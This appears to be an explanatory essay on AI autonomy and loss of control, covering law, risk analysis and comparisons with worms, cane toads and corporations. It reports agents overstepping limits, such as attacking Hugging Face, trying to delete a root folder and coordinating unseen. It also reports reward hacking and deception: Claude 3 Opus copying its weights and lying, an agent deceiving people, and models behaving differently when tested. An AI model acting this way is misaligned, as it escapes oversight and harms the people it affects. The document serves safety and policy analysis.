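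"Weakly plausible" therefore describes the quality of the evidence and which way it points. It is not a probability, and it does not mean "unlikely". A doctor might describe a drug in a similar way if a few small trials suggested that it worked. Uuk and colleagues apply the same label to loss of control as a whole, but as a summary rather than a calculated result, because they have no model of how the eight properties combine.

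The biggest weakness was realism, and no study got the best rating for whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. In an Apollo Research experiment that Fortune describes, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus copied what it believed to be its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, to another server and later lied about it. But the researchers had strongly instructed the models to pursue a goal, so the experiment shows that a model can behave this way without showing that it would in ordinary work. Uuk and colleagues add that a fully realistic test of the most dangerous properties might be irresponsible.

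The verdicts also depend on how strict the raters are. Under stricter standards, only strategic deception would still be weakly plausible, and most of the other properties would be speculative. Under looser standards, agency and strategic deception would become highly plausible. All three raters list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger controls on AI, and they chose studies partly for how influential they were, which favours striking results. Either factor might be expected to push the verdicts upwards, but the verdicts were still cautious.

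The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, and its main text does not discuss the incidents of 2026, some of which are directly relevant. The Hugging Face attack involved large-scale reward hacking against a real company, and nobody had told the agents to pursue their goal at all costs or staged a crisis for them. AISI's agent deceived real people. These cases help to answer the objection that such behaviour occurs only in contrived experiments, though all of them arose in tests or training rather than ordinary use. The review's verdict on situational awareness already looks out of date. It rests largely on older models that failed tests of it, but by November Claude Fable 5.2 could recognize a published test and recall details of how it worked.

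Incidents are weaker evidence than controlled experiments, however. AISI counted its runs, but for most of the other cases nobody outside the company knows how many similar agents did nothing wrong, or what would have happened with different instructions. Transcripts can also support more than one interpretation of why an agent acted as it did. The incidents therefore add much more to the evidence that agents will break rules to complete a task than to the evidence that they have lasting aims of their own. No agent described here resisted being shut down or copied itself elsewhere to survive, so the incidents add little evidence of self-preservation or autonomous replication.

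## How law and risk management deal with autonomy

Lawmakers, like designers, cannot list everything an autonomous system should not do. Instead, they have two main ways to limit the danger. They can restrict what the system decides by itself, for example by requiring a person's approval for certain actions, or restrict the conditions in which it operates. A town might let a delivery robot choose its own route, but only on pavements and in daylight. Liability law settles who pays for the harm that still occurs.

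### Operational design domains

Rules for driverless cars rely heavily on restricting the conditions in which the cars may drive. A car's maker states its operational design domain, which can specify road types, a map area, a speed range, weather and time of day. For example, Uber's test cars returned to the road eight months after the fatal crash in Tempe, but only at up to 25 miles per hour and never at night or in wet weather, according to *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy* (Chesterman, 2019).

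These limits would have helped even if Uber had not improved the software. Braking distance grows roughly with the square of speed, so a car at 25 miles per hour needs about 41% of the distance it would need at 39, the speed in Tempe. The limits on weather and darkness also reduce the number of different disturbances the car faces, so by Ashby's law of requisite variety it can manage with fewer responses.

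Regulators can widen a domain as evidence accumulates. UN Regulation No. 157, an international rule for automated lane keeping in cars, at first allowed speeds of up to 60 kilometres per hour on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a barrier between opposing traffic. A 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130.

A car must also detect when it is about to leave its domain. On the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale, a car at level 3 then signals a person to take over, while a car at level 4 can stop safely without help. Chesterman reports that several manufacturers planned to skip level 3 because people who aren't driving seldom stay alert enough to be a useful backup.

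The people who define a domain can only include conditions they have thought of. San Francisco's power failure happened on streets where Waymo's cars were supposed to be driving, and limits on place, speed and weather would not have excluded it. Domains are also harder to define for software agents. A company can give an agent a list of permitted websites, but the people who run those sites can change them at any time.

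### The American rules for autonomous weapons

An enemy will deliberately create conditions that a weapon's designers did not expect. The US has had a policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. The latest version cited here, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. The directive sets requirements but bans no particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023).

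The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons restricts how decisions about these weapons are made and the surroundings in which they operate. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or get further input from its operator. The directive waives the senior review for some supervised weapons that defend occupied bases and vehicles against sudden attacks, where the task is narrow and the location is known.

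The directive also requires tests showing that a weapon works as expected against adaptive adversaries who take realistic countermeasures. This standard is much harder to meet than a low average failure rate. Suppose one decoy design in 1,000 fools a weapon. If testers choose designs at random, the weapon will fail in about 0.1% of trials. An enemy who discovers the right design will use it every time, and the failure rate could approach 100%. The 2012 version acknowledged this kind of problem. Its list of possible causes of failure, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, includes jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield".

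A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the policy within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* criticized the use of several incompatible definitions of autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that there is no agreed international definition either. A yearly review makes sense for a technology that changes quickly, although developers may replace a model several times between reviews.

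Military doctrine is moving towards more autonomy. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes targeting principles that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. Under these principles, future systems would have AI initiate actions while people monitor it, whereas at present a person initiates them. The principles also state that future warfare may be fast enough to require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Both statements can be true, since the first is about the future. But a person who only monitors is in the position that Bainbridge warned about.

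### How European law defines autonomy

Earlier lawmakers often assumed there would be a human operator. Chesterman cites the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, under which every moving vehicle "shall have a driver". Under an amendment in force since 2022, an automated driving system satisfies this rule if it meets certain technical and legal conditions.

The EU's AI Act instead includes autonomy in its definition of an AI system. Under Article 3, an AI system is machine-based, operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". It must also infer from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. The Act's preamble explains autonomy as some independence from human involvement, and adaptiveness as the ability to learn during use. Because of the word "may", a model that stops learning before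 its release still counts as an AI system. A simple thermostat does not count, because it only carries out a rule that people wrote.

Autonomy therefore helps determine whether the Act applies, but has less influence on how strict its requirements are. The strictest duties depend mainly on a system's purpose, such as screening job applicants. For general-purpose models, they depend on capability, which the Act presumes to be high if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission may consider autonomy when deciding whether a model below that threshold should face the same duties.

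A system that keeps learning may come to differ from the version that was assessed. Under the Act, the provider of a high-risk system can describe in advance how the system will change, and those changes don't require a new assessment. This works well if the provider knows, for example, that the system will adjust to each user's accent. It is less useful for a system that learns in an open environment, where the provider may be unable to predict the changes.

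### Who is responsible for harm that nobody foresaw

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and can control it. The maker and operator of a learning machine may have neither this knowledge nor this control. According to Matthias, it would then be unjust to hold anyone responsible, so society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they cause.

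This argument seems incomplete, because people also control whether to release a machine, where to use it and which limits to set. A company that knows its robot will sometimes do unexpected things can be to blame for releasing it near a school, even if nobody could have predicted the particular accident. A gap in responsibility is more plausible when everyone involved took sensible precautions. Even then, the law can require somebody to pay without blaming them, which is called strict liability.

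Scherer worried that courts might not do this. A court could treat what a system learned after its release as a superseding cause, an intervening event that frees the original wrongdoer from liability. The victim might then get nothing. It can also be hard to work out which of many contributors caused the problem. Scherer noted that users had modified one free machine-learning library more than 18,000 times by April 2015, some of them anonymously. By contrast, engineers and mechanics understand how the roughly 30,000 parts of a car interact.

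Liability after the event is also a weak deterrent against disasters. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a system with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the company can lose no more than it has, so its expected loss is only $10 million. It would have no financial reason to spend $20 million a year to remove the risk, although removing it would be worth far more than that to everyone else. Paying damages afterward also cannot undo the harm if people are killed.

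Scherer therefore proposed that a public agency certify AI systems before their release. Makers and operators of certified systems would have limited liability, and those of uncertified ones would face strict liability. He worried that small, scattered groups could develop AI out of regulators' sight, but he expected large, visible companies to make the most significant advances. That has largely proved right, and it makes certification more practical, though the agency would still face all the difficulties of testing described earlier.

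The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, addresses part of Scherer's concern. Member states must adopt it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. It counts software as a product, and courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning. Under the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Victims still have to prove a defect, but a court can presume one if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely.

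The directive leaves some gaps. Manufacturers can escape liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time was not enough to discover the defect, unless a country has removed this defence. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to property or loss of data that they don't use professionally, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on other laws. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability that would have made fault easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

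Compensation also doesn't address every objection to autonomy. Chesterman distinguishes three problems, each with its own typical example:

- Driverless cars raise the practical problem of managing risk, including who pays after an accident.
- Autonomous weapons raise the moral problem of whether a machine should make certain decisions at all, such as whom to kill.
- Algorithms that decide people's rights for a public authority raise a problem of legitimacy, because they may treat people purely as means and not as ends.

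Better performance helps most with the first problem. An algorithm could award welfare benefits more accurately than any official and still be illegitimate if nobody had to justify its decisions to the people affected. The second and third problems don't depend much on a changing environment, and would remain even if engineers could predict every decision.

### Treating safety as a problem of control

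Risk assessors often describe the danger of autonomy as loss of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes the definition in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily follow to help them comply with the AI Act. The definition covers risks from people losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The possible causes it lists, including deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changes in the model's goals, are all things a model might actively do, and it does not mention passive causes.

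Barrett and colleagues use STAMP, a method from safety engineering that covers both kinds. STAMP treats safety as keeping a system within certain limits, and an accident as a failure of the controls meant to keep it there. Traditional methods are used mainly to find parts that could break, and they work best if the system behaves predictably and doesn't learn. STAMP can also be used to find cases in which every part works as designed but the combination is dangerous, a concern similar to that of Perrow's theory of normal accidents.

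Its technique for finding hazards, STPA, has four steps. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the states that could lead to them, draw a diagram of who or what controls what, identify control actions that could be unsafe, and work out what could cause each one. A control action can be unsafe in four ways, and the brakes in Tempe illustrate most of them.

| How a control action can be unsafe | Example |
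|---|---|
| It does not happen when necessary | Uber's software would not brake hard if a crash was unavoidable |
| It happens when it is dangerous | Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would cause violent braking |
| It happens too early, too late or in the wrong order | The software held back its braking for one second |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | A car might release its brakes while a pedestrian is still in its path |

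Uber's solution to the second problem created the third. An analyst looking only for broken parts could have missed this, because the delay worked as intended. The method would have led analysts to ask what happens if the car's picture of the road is wrong, although it would not by itself have revealed that the software kept misclassifying a pedestrian with a bicycle.

Barrett and colleagues apply the method to a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. They acknowledge that they cover only a simple arrangement of controller and controlled process. They do not fully address groups of AI agents, systems that modify themselves or systems without a single controller, which are some of the hardest cases. They also do not address whether a company should build a given system at all.

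### How developers handle the risks

In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers building AI agents for users. The developers linked particular qualities of their agents to particular risks, and often reduced a risk by restricting the quality behind it.

| Quality | Associated risk | Developers who raised it | Typical restriction | Developers who used it |
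|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The agent breaks its rules | 8 | Users approve risky actions | 7 |
| Complex environment | Attackers or the agent itself damage connected tools and data | 10 | Fewer, more narrowly defined tools | 8 |
| Complex goals | Inaccurate results, with errors that build up over many steps | 19 | Easier tasks and regular check-ins | 5 |
| Adaptability | Nobody can reproduce what the agent did | 8 | Fixed workflows and responses | 15 |

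One developer's security team found an agent trying to delete a computer's root folder, which contains everything else on the machine. Another developer replaced a structured search with an agent that wrote its own queries. The agent adapted better to users' questions but gave less repeatable results, and the team eventually turned it into a "predefined workflow", in effect going back from autonomy to automation.

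Twelve of the developers said such restrictions involved a trade-off between safety and performance, and 22 mentioned the extra engineering work. Seventeen worried that the controls were themselves unreliable, often because another language model did the checking. One said, "you are introducing another point of failure". The developers were also much more concerned with risks that threatened their product than with wider ones, such as job losses, which suggests that the market alone won't make companies deal with harm to outsiders.

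The study is limited because all the developers worked for one company and Lee and colleagues chose people who had already dealt with such risks. The counts show how many developers mentioned an issue in an interview, not how often it occurs. Still, the study supports the idea that the risks come from the same qualities that make agents useful. Companies can remove much of the danger by limiting those qualities, but then they lose much of the reason for building an agent.

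### Proposals to ban or ration autonomy

Some researchers want to rule out the highest levels of autonomy. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks agents on five levels by how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the output determines which path the program takes, which tools it uses and whether it continues. At the highest level, the model writes and runs new code. Mitchell and colleagues, who worked at Hugging Face, compared the benefits and risks for values such as privacy, safety and efficiency. They found that risks to people increase with autonomy, and saw no clear benefit in full autonomy that would justify those risks. They recommend agents that leave people some control.

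In 1980, American computers falsely indicated that over 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. This is a powerful argument for human judgment before a catastrophic and irreversible action, but it is less relevant to an agent that tidies up spreadsheets.

Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, use a different scale. Its lowest level of autonomy is pursuing set objectives, the next is adapting to a changing environment, and the highest is developing one's own objectives. They oppose the highest level without responsible human oversight. An ordinary coding agent that writes and runs programs to carry out a user's request would be at the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale but not of this one. Mitchell and colleagues also describe full autonomy more narrowly, as running code "beyond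 predefined constraints", which would exempt a coding agent that stays within its limits. A legislator's choice among these definitions would determine whether a ban affected hardly any current products or a large part of the software industry.

In *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, Osogami (2025) proposes limiting autonomy by capping how many actions an agent may take before a person steps in. He considers the AI Act's threshold for training insufficient because much of an agent's ability now comes from computation it does while working. Under the simplest version of his rule, an agent may take T actions in a row once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk. Developers would tell a regulator which actions the agent can take, what its limit is, and why shorter sequences are safe. Osogami's main concern is human extinction, and he argues that anyone can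 count an agent's actions, while nobody can observe the state of the whole world to check whether the agent is making it dangerous.

An agent's actions are easy to count, but the evidence is hard to gather because there are so many possible sequences. If an agent can choose among 10 actions at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of 20 actions, and regulators could test only a tiny sample. Osogami accepts that length is also a rough guide to danger, since an agent can delete a database in one step or spend 1,000 steps harmlessly correcting a document. He would exclude actions that are dangerous by themselves, but whether an action is dangerous often depends on the situation. Agents can also divide a long plan among themselves. Osogami would count their actions together, but he has no solution for agents that cooperate without their controllers' knowledge, as OpenAI's agents did before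 they attacked Hugging Face.

The main objection to all these proposals is that they sacrifice benefits. Osogami intends his rule to slow the growth of autonomous abilities. Adewumi and colleagues respond to the argument that people are a bottleneck by saying that removing them would make people redundant and take away their sense of value. That reply doesn't address cases where the machine is safer. At the crash rates reported earlier, Waymo's cars had about 840 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had. A law requiring an attentive driver in every car would have prevented that service, and might have made its passengers and other road users less safe.

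The objection is weaker for most software agents, which have no such record. The kind of autonomy a rule restricts also matters. Waymo's cars choose their own manoeuvres, but they don't choose their own objectives, and they drive only where the company lets them. A rule that required approval only for irreversible actions would slow an agent down much less than one that interrupted it after every 50 steps. Some of the IBM developers already design their agents so that users can undo anything the agents do. Others pointed out that this isn't always possible. A person's approval is most worth the delay when an action can't be undone.

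## Whether other technologies raise the same concern

People lived with things they could not fully predict or control long before they built AI agents. Shepherds leave dogs to guard sheep overnight, and governments have released animals and viruses to fight pests. Asking the same six questions about each case can help show whether AI agents raise a new concern. Does it act without direction, adapt, pursue goals, plan around obstacles and work in many domains? And can people recall it, meaning stop and remove it after its release?

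| Case | Acts without direction | Adapts | Pursues goals | Plans around obstacles | Works in many domains | People can recall it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactor | Partly | No | No | No | No | Mostly |
| Nuclear weapon | No | No | No | No | No | Only before launch |
| Engineered pathogen | Yes | Yes, by evolving | No | No | No | Rarely |
| Gene drive | Yes | Slightly | No | No | No | Doubtful |
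| Cane toad | Yes | Yes | Yes, simple ones | No | No | No |
| Morris worm | Yes | No | Only its author's | No | No | Yes, within days |
| Dog | Yes | Yes | Yes | A little | A few | Usually |
| Corporation | Yes, through people | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Slowly |
| Market | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | They can pause it |
| AI agent | Yes | Partly | Yes, judging by behaviour | Yes | Yes | Usually, so far |

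Several of the table's answers are debatable, including some in the last row. A writer for the Internet Governance Project, a research group on internet policy, objects that people decide which tasks AI performs, and that AI doesn't care about anything except what people tell it to. But an AI agent can meet the table's criteria without caring about anything. Nobody told the agents that attacked Hugging Face to look for information about how a test was scored, yet they spent days doing so. The answer for adapting is "partly" because most models stop learning when their developers release them, although an agent's behaviour still changes as its record of the task grows.

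Whether people can recall an AI agent depends on where it runs. A company can switch off a model on its own servers, but it can't take back a model that people have downloaded. *You can't just unplug superintelligence* points out that nobody has eradicated computer viruses by pulling a plug. The comparison is limited because a virus can run on almost any computer, while the largest models need expensive hardware. An AI-driven worm would be worse than either alone. A reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *AI Worm* (2026) quotes a paper about such a worm, which has no single point of control that anyone could take offline.

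### Reactors and weapons

A nuclear reactor's power can rise faster than its operators can respond. Each splitting uranium atom releases neutrons that split more atoms, and in a typical reactor each round takes about a ten-thousandth of a second. If every round were 0.1% larger than the one before, the power would rise about 22,000-fold in a second (1.001¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). Operators can control a reactor because a small share of the neutrons, about 0.65% for uranium-235, emerge seconds later. As long as the reaction depends on these late neutrons, the same 0.1% increase per round takes about a minute to nearly triple the power.

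Engineers could work this out in advance because the reaction follows known equations and does not adapt to get around the control rods. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite reactors as proof that speed alone does not have to prevent human control. People build narrow automatic tools to handle the fast parts and stay in charge of the whole system.

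Reactor accidents have often involved facts that somebody already knew. At Chernobyl in 1986, inserting the control rods briefly sped up the reaction in part of the core. Soviet engineers had noticed this effect at another plant in 1983, but the operators at Chernobyl didn't know about it. The table's entry for recall is "mostly" because operators can stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel stays hot. The reactors running at Fukushima in 2011 shut down automatically after the earthquake but melted down after the tsunami knocked out their cooling.

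A nuclear weapon can do more damage than anything else in the table but has almost none of the listed properties. It goes off when people decide to use it or make a mistake, so the danger comes mostly from governments and the systems that advise them. Governments have slowed the spread of these weapons by controlling enriched uranium. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, note that AI has no such physical bottleneck, because the basic techniques are well known and other states can catch up within months. This makes AI harder to contain than nuclear weapons, for reasons unrelated to autonomy.

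### The cane toad

In 1935, officials in the Australian state of Queensland imported 102 cane toads from Hawaii to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. They relied on reports that toads had reduced beetle grubs in Puerto Rico, and they bred the toads and released thousands. The toads did little to control the beetles, partly because adult beetles feed high on the cane, where toads can't reach them. They also ate many other things, bred quickly and poisoned native predators that tried to eat them.

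The officials' mistakes resemble some that people make with AI. The officials judged the toads by their performance in another environment, and they considered the effect on beetles but overlooked most of the toads' other possible effects. Walter Froggatt, a retired entomologist, did warn that the toad could become a major pest, and the federal government briefly banned further releases before allowing them again in 1936.

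The toads also changed after their release. *Invasion and the evolution of speed in toads* (Phillips, Brown and colleagues, 2006) found that toads at the front of the invasion had longer legs and moved faster than those behind. The front advanced about 10 kilometres a year in the early decades and more than 50 by the 2000s. The fastest toads reach new territory first and breed with each other there, so each generation at the front tends to be faster than the last. The toads reached Western Australia, about 1,800 kilometres from the first release sites, after about 74 years, rather than the 180 it would have taken at their original speed.

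The toad acts without direction, adapts, and pursues food and mates in an open environment, but it doesn't plan. Florance, Webb and colleagues (2011) fenced toads off from artificial water sources in a dry part of Australia, and many toads died trying to get to the water. A toad can't work out another way past a good fence, so people can contain toads in dry country even though they can no longer remove them from the continent.

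The toad shows that AI is not the first thing people have released that acts on its own and gets out of control. It also shows that damage doesn't require much ability. One toad can do very little harm, but the many millions descended from the original 102 have done a lot.

### Gene drives, pathogens and dogs

A gene drive is a piece of DNA that gets itself inherited more often than chance would allow. An animal with one copy of an ordinary gene passes it to half its offspring, but with a perfect gene drive it passes the drive to all of them. Let q be the share of gene copies in a population that lack the drive. If the animals mate at random and the drive does them no harm, an offspring can get a copy without the drive only from a parent that has no drive at all, so in the next generation

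q′ = q²

If a gene drive starts at 1% of copies of a gene, it makes up 27% after five generations, 72% after seven, and more than 99.99% after ten. An ordinary gene with no effect on survival would stay at about 1%. Scientists want to use gene drives against malaria mosquitoes because they spread this quickly. In practice, mutations can make animals resistant to the drive. A second drive might undo the first, but nobody can be sure of that before trying it in the wild.

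Pathogens spread just as mindlessly. In 1995, Australian scientists were testing a virus on rabbits on Wardang Island, off South Australia. The virus reached the mainland, probably carried by flies, before the government had approved its release, and it killed millions of rabbits. An engineered pathogen could escape in the same way, and would also evolve.

The table gives pathogens "no" for planning because they evolve through trial and error in the world. When bacteria become resistant to a drug, which can look like planning, most variants fail along the way, and doctors may notice that the drug is working less well. A planning agent can reject a bad idea without acting on it, so its supervisors may see only the attempt that works.

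Of the living things in the table, dogs are the closest to AI agents. A guard dog works alone, learns, wants things, and may find a gap in a fence. The law has long dealt with this by making owners pay for harm, often without proof of carelessness if they knew the dog was dangerous. But people have bred dogs for thousands of years and know fairly well what a dog might do. A dog can also be in only one place, and if it learns to open a gate, other dogs don't immediately know how, whereas a fault in a widely used model is present in every copy.

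### The Morris worm and things that copy themselves

On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer, to measure the size of the internet. According to Silicon Prairies' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), it reached about 6,000 machines within hours, roughly 10% of the internet, and slowed many of them to a halt. The 10% figure is uncertain, because the programmer Paul Graham, a friend of Morris, has said that it began as somebody's guess.

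The worm guessed passwords and exploited flaws in several common programs, moving on to another method when one failed. Morris had chosen all the methods and the worm couldn't invent another, so it wasn't planning around obstacles. He also expected that administrators might try to block the worm by making their machines report that they already had a copy, so he made it install itself anyway one time in seven. A machine that other copies contacted 70 times would end up with about ten more. This rule caused most of the damage, because each copy used up some of the machine's computing power.

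Morris lost control of the worm almost immediately. Silicon Prairies reports that he briefly considered releasing a second worm to stop the first. A friend posted instructions for stopping it that night, but the worm's disruption of the network badly delayed the message. Programmers at several universities analysed the worm and had it largely under control within a few days. They succeeded because the worm kept using the same methods. Gizmodo's *How Much Longer Before Our First AI Catastrophe?* adds that the US government then funded a centre to respond to such threats, and that Morris was fined.

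This was a loss of control in Scherer's sense. The worm had no intelligence, but autonomy and poor foresight were enough to cause it in an environment that Morris had not understood. An AI agent could repeat his mistake and, unlike the worm, look for a new method after people blocked the old ones.

In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), the computer scientist Bill Joy worried about AI alongside other technologies that could copy themselves: genetic engineering, nanotechnology (machines on the scale of molecules) and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines. He argued that a bomb explodes only once, while a self-copying machine or organism can become many. He also thought these technologies were more dangerous than twentieth-century weapons because they might require only knowledge, not rare materials or large factories. He concluded that people should give up research in the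 most dangerous areas.

If Joy is right, AI is one of several dangerous self-replicating technologies rather than a distinctive concern on its own. The table partly supports him, since pathogens, gene drives, toads and worms all multiply and are mostly hard to recall. So far, however, AI agents fit this group only weakly. People make nearly all the copies of a model, and no agent in the 2026 incidents described earlier copied itself elsewhere to survive. Training the most advanced models also takes enormous data centres, which Joy did not expect, although copying a finished model is easy. A focus on replication also leaves out planning, which most clearly separates AI agents from organisms such as toads.

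### Corporations and markets

The philosopher Christian List argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that corporations and AI systems are both non-human agents that pursue goals and affect society, and that both make it hard to decide who should be held responsible for what they do. If he is right, people have been managing artificial agents, in the form of corporations, for centuries.

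Although a corporation is made up of people, its goals are not simply theirs. List and Philip Pettit had earlier shown this with examples like the following. Three directors agree to launch a product only if it is both safe and profitable.

| | Is it safe? | Is it profitable? | Launch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
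| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on the two reasons and follows the result, the company will launch a product that two of its three directors oppose. The decision comes from the voting procedure as well as from the directors, and changing their minds might not be enough to change it.

Corporations also evade tests. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that recognized an official emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test lasted. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had uncovered the discrepancy by measuring emissions during ordinary driving. Regulators therefore had to deal with this problem in cars well before anyone reported AI models behaving better when watched.

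But people at Volkswagen had to write that software and keep quiet about it. A corporation acts through employees, any of whom might refuse, warn the authorities or fear prison. This didn't stop Volkswagen, but it slows wrongdoing and means there are people the law can punish. An AI agent can carry out a plan without persuading anyone to help. It can't go to prison, and a fine affects only its owner. It can also copy itself a thousand times in an afternoon, which a corporation can't do.

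List's proposals take some of this into account. He would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers had built them to respond to moral considerations, or if somebody had agreed in advance to take on the liability. The second condition is already workable, but nobody can yet verify that a system meets the first.

His comparison is the most serious challenge to the view that AI's combination of properties is new. Corporations have all these properties, so the combination is new only among machines. The history of corporations isn't very reassuring. Chin and colleagues point out that control is always relative to a particular group, and a company's shareholders can control it firmly while its neighbours can do nothing about its pollution.

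Markets are less like agents, because a market as a whole has no goal that it would defend. A ban on alcohol soon leads to smuggling, but individual smugglers do the planning, though the market may appear to. An exchange can also pause trading, as the Chicago Mercantile Exchange did in the 2010 flash crash. Markets are still a useful comparison for groups of AI agents, because both can produce results that no participant intended.

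### Vold and Harris on the control problem

Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, examine three ways AI might threaten humanity's survival: loss of control, an arms race, and use as a weapon. They consider only loss of control new to AI, since nuclear weapons raise similar problems of rivalry and misuse. They write that the control problem did not exist before people began building intelligent systems.

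They reconstruct the argument for it in steps:

1. Someone could build an AI system with a decisive advantage over every other form of intelligence.
2. People might be unable to control such a system.
3. A system's abilities don't determine its goals, so the system might also have goals that conflict with human values.
4. AI systems will probably pursue instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources, that harm human interests.
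5. It is therefore possible to build an AI system that threatens humanity's existence.

The argument concludes only that this is possible. Vold and Harris call it a very low probability risk that depends on assumptions about future systems' motives and powers. They think AI would be more likely to cause extinction indirectly, for instance by taking resources people need, than by setting out to kill everyone. They also reject the objection that the argument treats machines as human, since the argument doesn't require machines to be malicious or conscious.

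Vold and Harris's claim that the problem is new is too strong. People have already lost control of things they released, such as the Morris worm and the cane toad. Intelligent rivals aren't new either. Vold and Harris mention the gorilla, whose future now depends more on people than on gorillas. But a technology that can detect an attempt to stop it and respond with a plan does seem new. They are right that AI differs in kind from earlier technologies in this respect, although people and corporations can do the same.

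The first step of the argument concerns capability rather than autonomy. But Vold and Harris add that even a narrow system, well short of superintelligence, might be dangerous if it controlled something critical, such as a stock market or military decisions. Autonomy matters in this case because the danger comes largely from what people let the system do alone.

In an arms race, by contrast, AI can be dangerous without acting autonomously. Nuclear deterrence relies on each side believing that some of its weapons would survive a first strike. If AI helped one country find another's missile submarines, the second might feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis, even if people were still making every decision. Vold and Harris also cite the point that the technology need not exist, as long as one side believes the other has it. Any invention that exposed submarines would create the same pressure,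 which supports their view that this risk isn't specific to AI.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the premise of the control problem because they don't accept the picture of AI as a separate, highly autonomous species. They call AI normal in the way electricity and the internet are. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that this doesn't mean mundane or predictable. The label still causes confusion. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Mounk told Narayanan that something on the scale of electricity seems pretty abnormal to him.

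Narayanan and Kapoor's main point about safety is that power, the ability to change one's environment, matters more than intelligence. Greater capability could lead to greater power, which could lead to a loss of control. Many researchers expect very capable systems to gain power and therefore try to make the systems' goals safe. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep such systems from getting dangerous amounts of power. They want to use methods that engineers know from other fields, such as giving each system only the access it needs, making it stop safely when something breaks, and keeping its actions reversible. They don't want a person to approve every step, because that person would start approving steps without checking them or the company would lose business to a less careful rival.

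They also expect people to adopt AI slowly where mistakes could do serious harm. Factories took decades to benefit from electric power because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. The health-software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help predict cases that doctors haven't noticed yet. They argue that such failures make institutions cautious.

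This caution is also supposed to catch agents with bad goals. If a company tells a robot to fetch paperclips as fast as possible and it steals them, the company will shut it down long before trusting it with anything important. The argument is convincing for a robot that behaves the same way everywhere, but much weaker for a model that recognizes tests and behaves differently during them, since its good record in minor jobs may not carry over to major ones. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception an engineering problem and note that AI also helps people detect it.

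In 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, before any slow adoption had begun. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. They said they had also been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking. They now say that controlling agents is an unsolved problem that needs urgent investment, though they still expect work on control to achieve more than further work on the models' goals.

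They also claim that the incidents support their belief in gradual change, because people noticed the agents' behaviour while it was still far from causing serious harm and the agents were bad at hiding it. This is encouraging, but the known incidents are the ones that agents failed to hide, so they can't show how often agents succeed in hiding their behaviour. The attack on Hugging Face at least shows that a very large operation can be too clumsy to stay secret for long.

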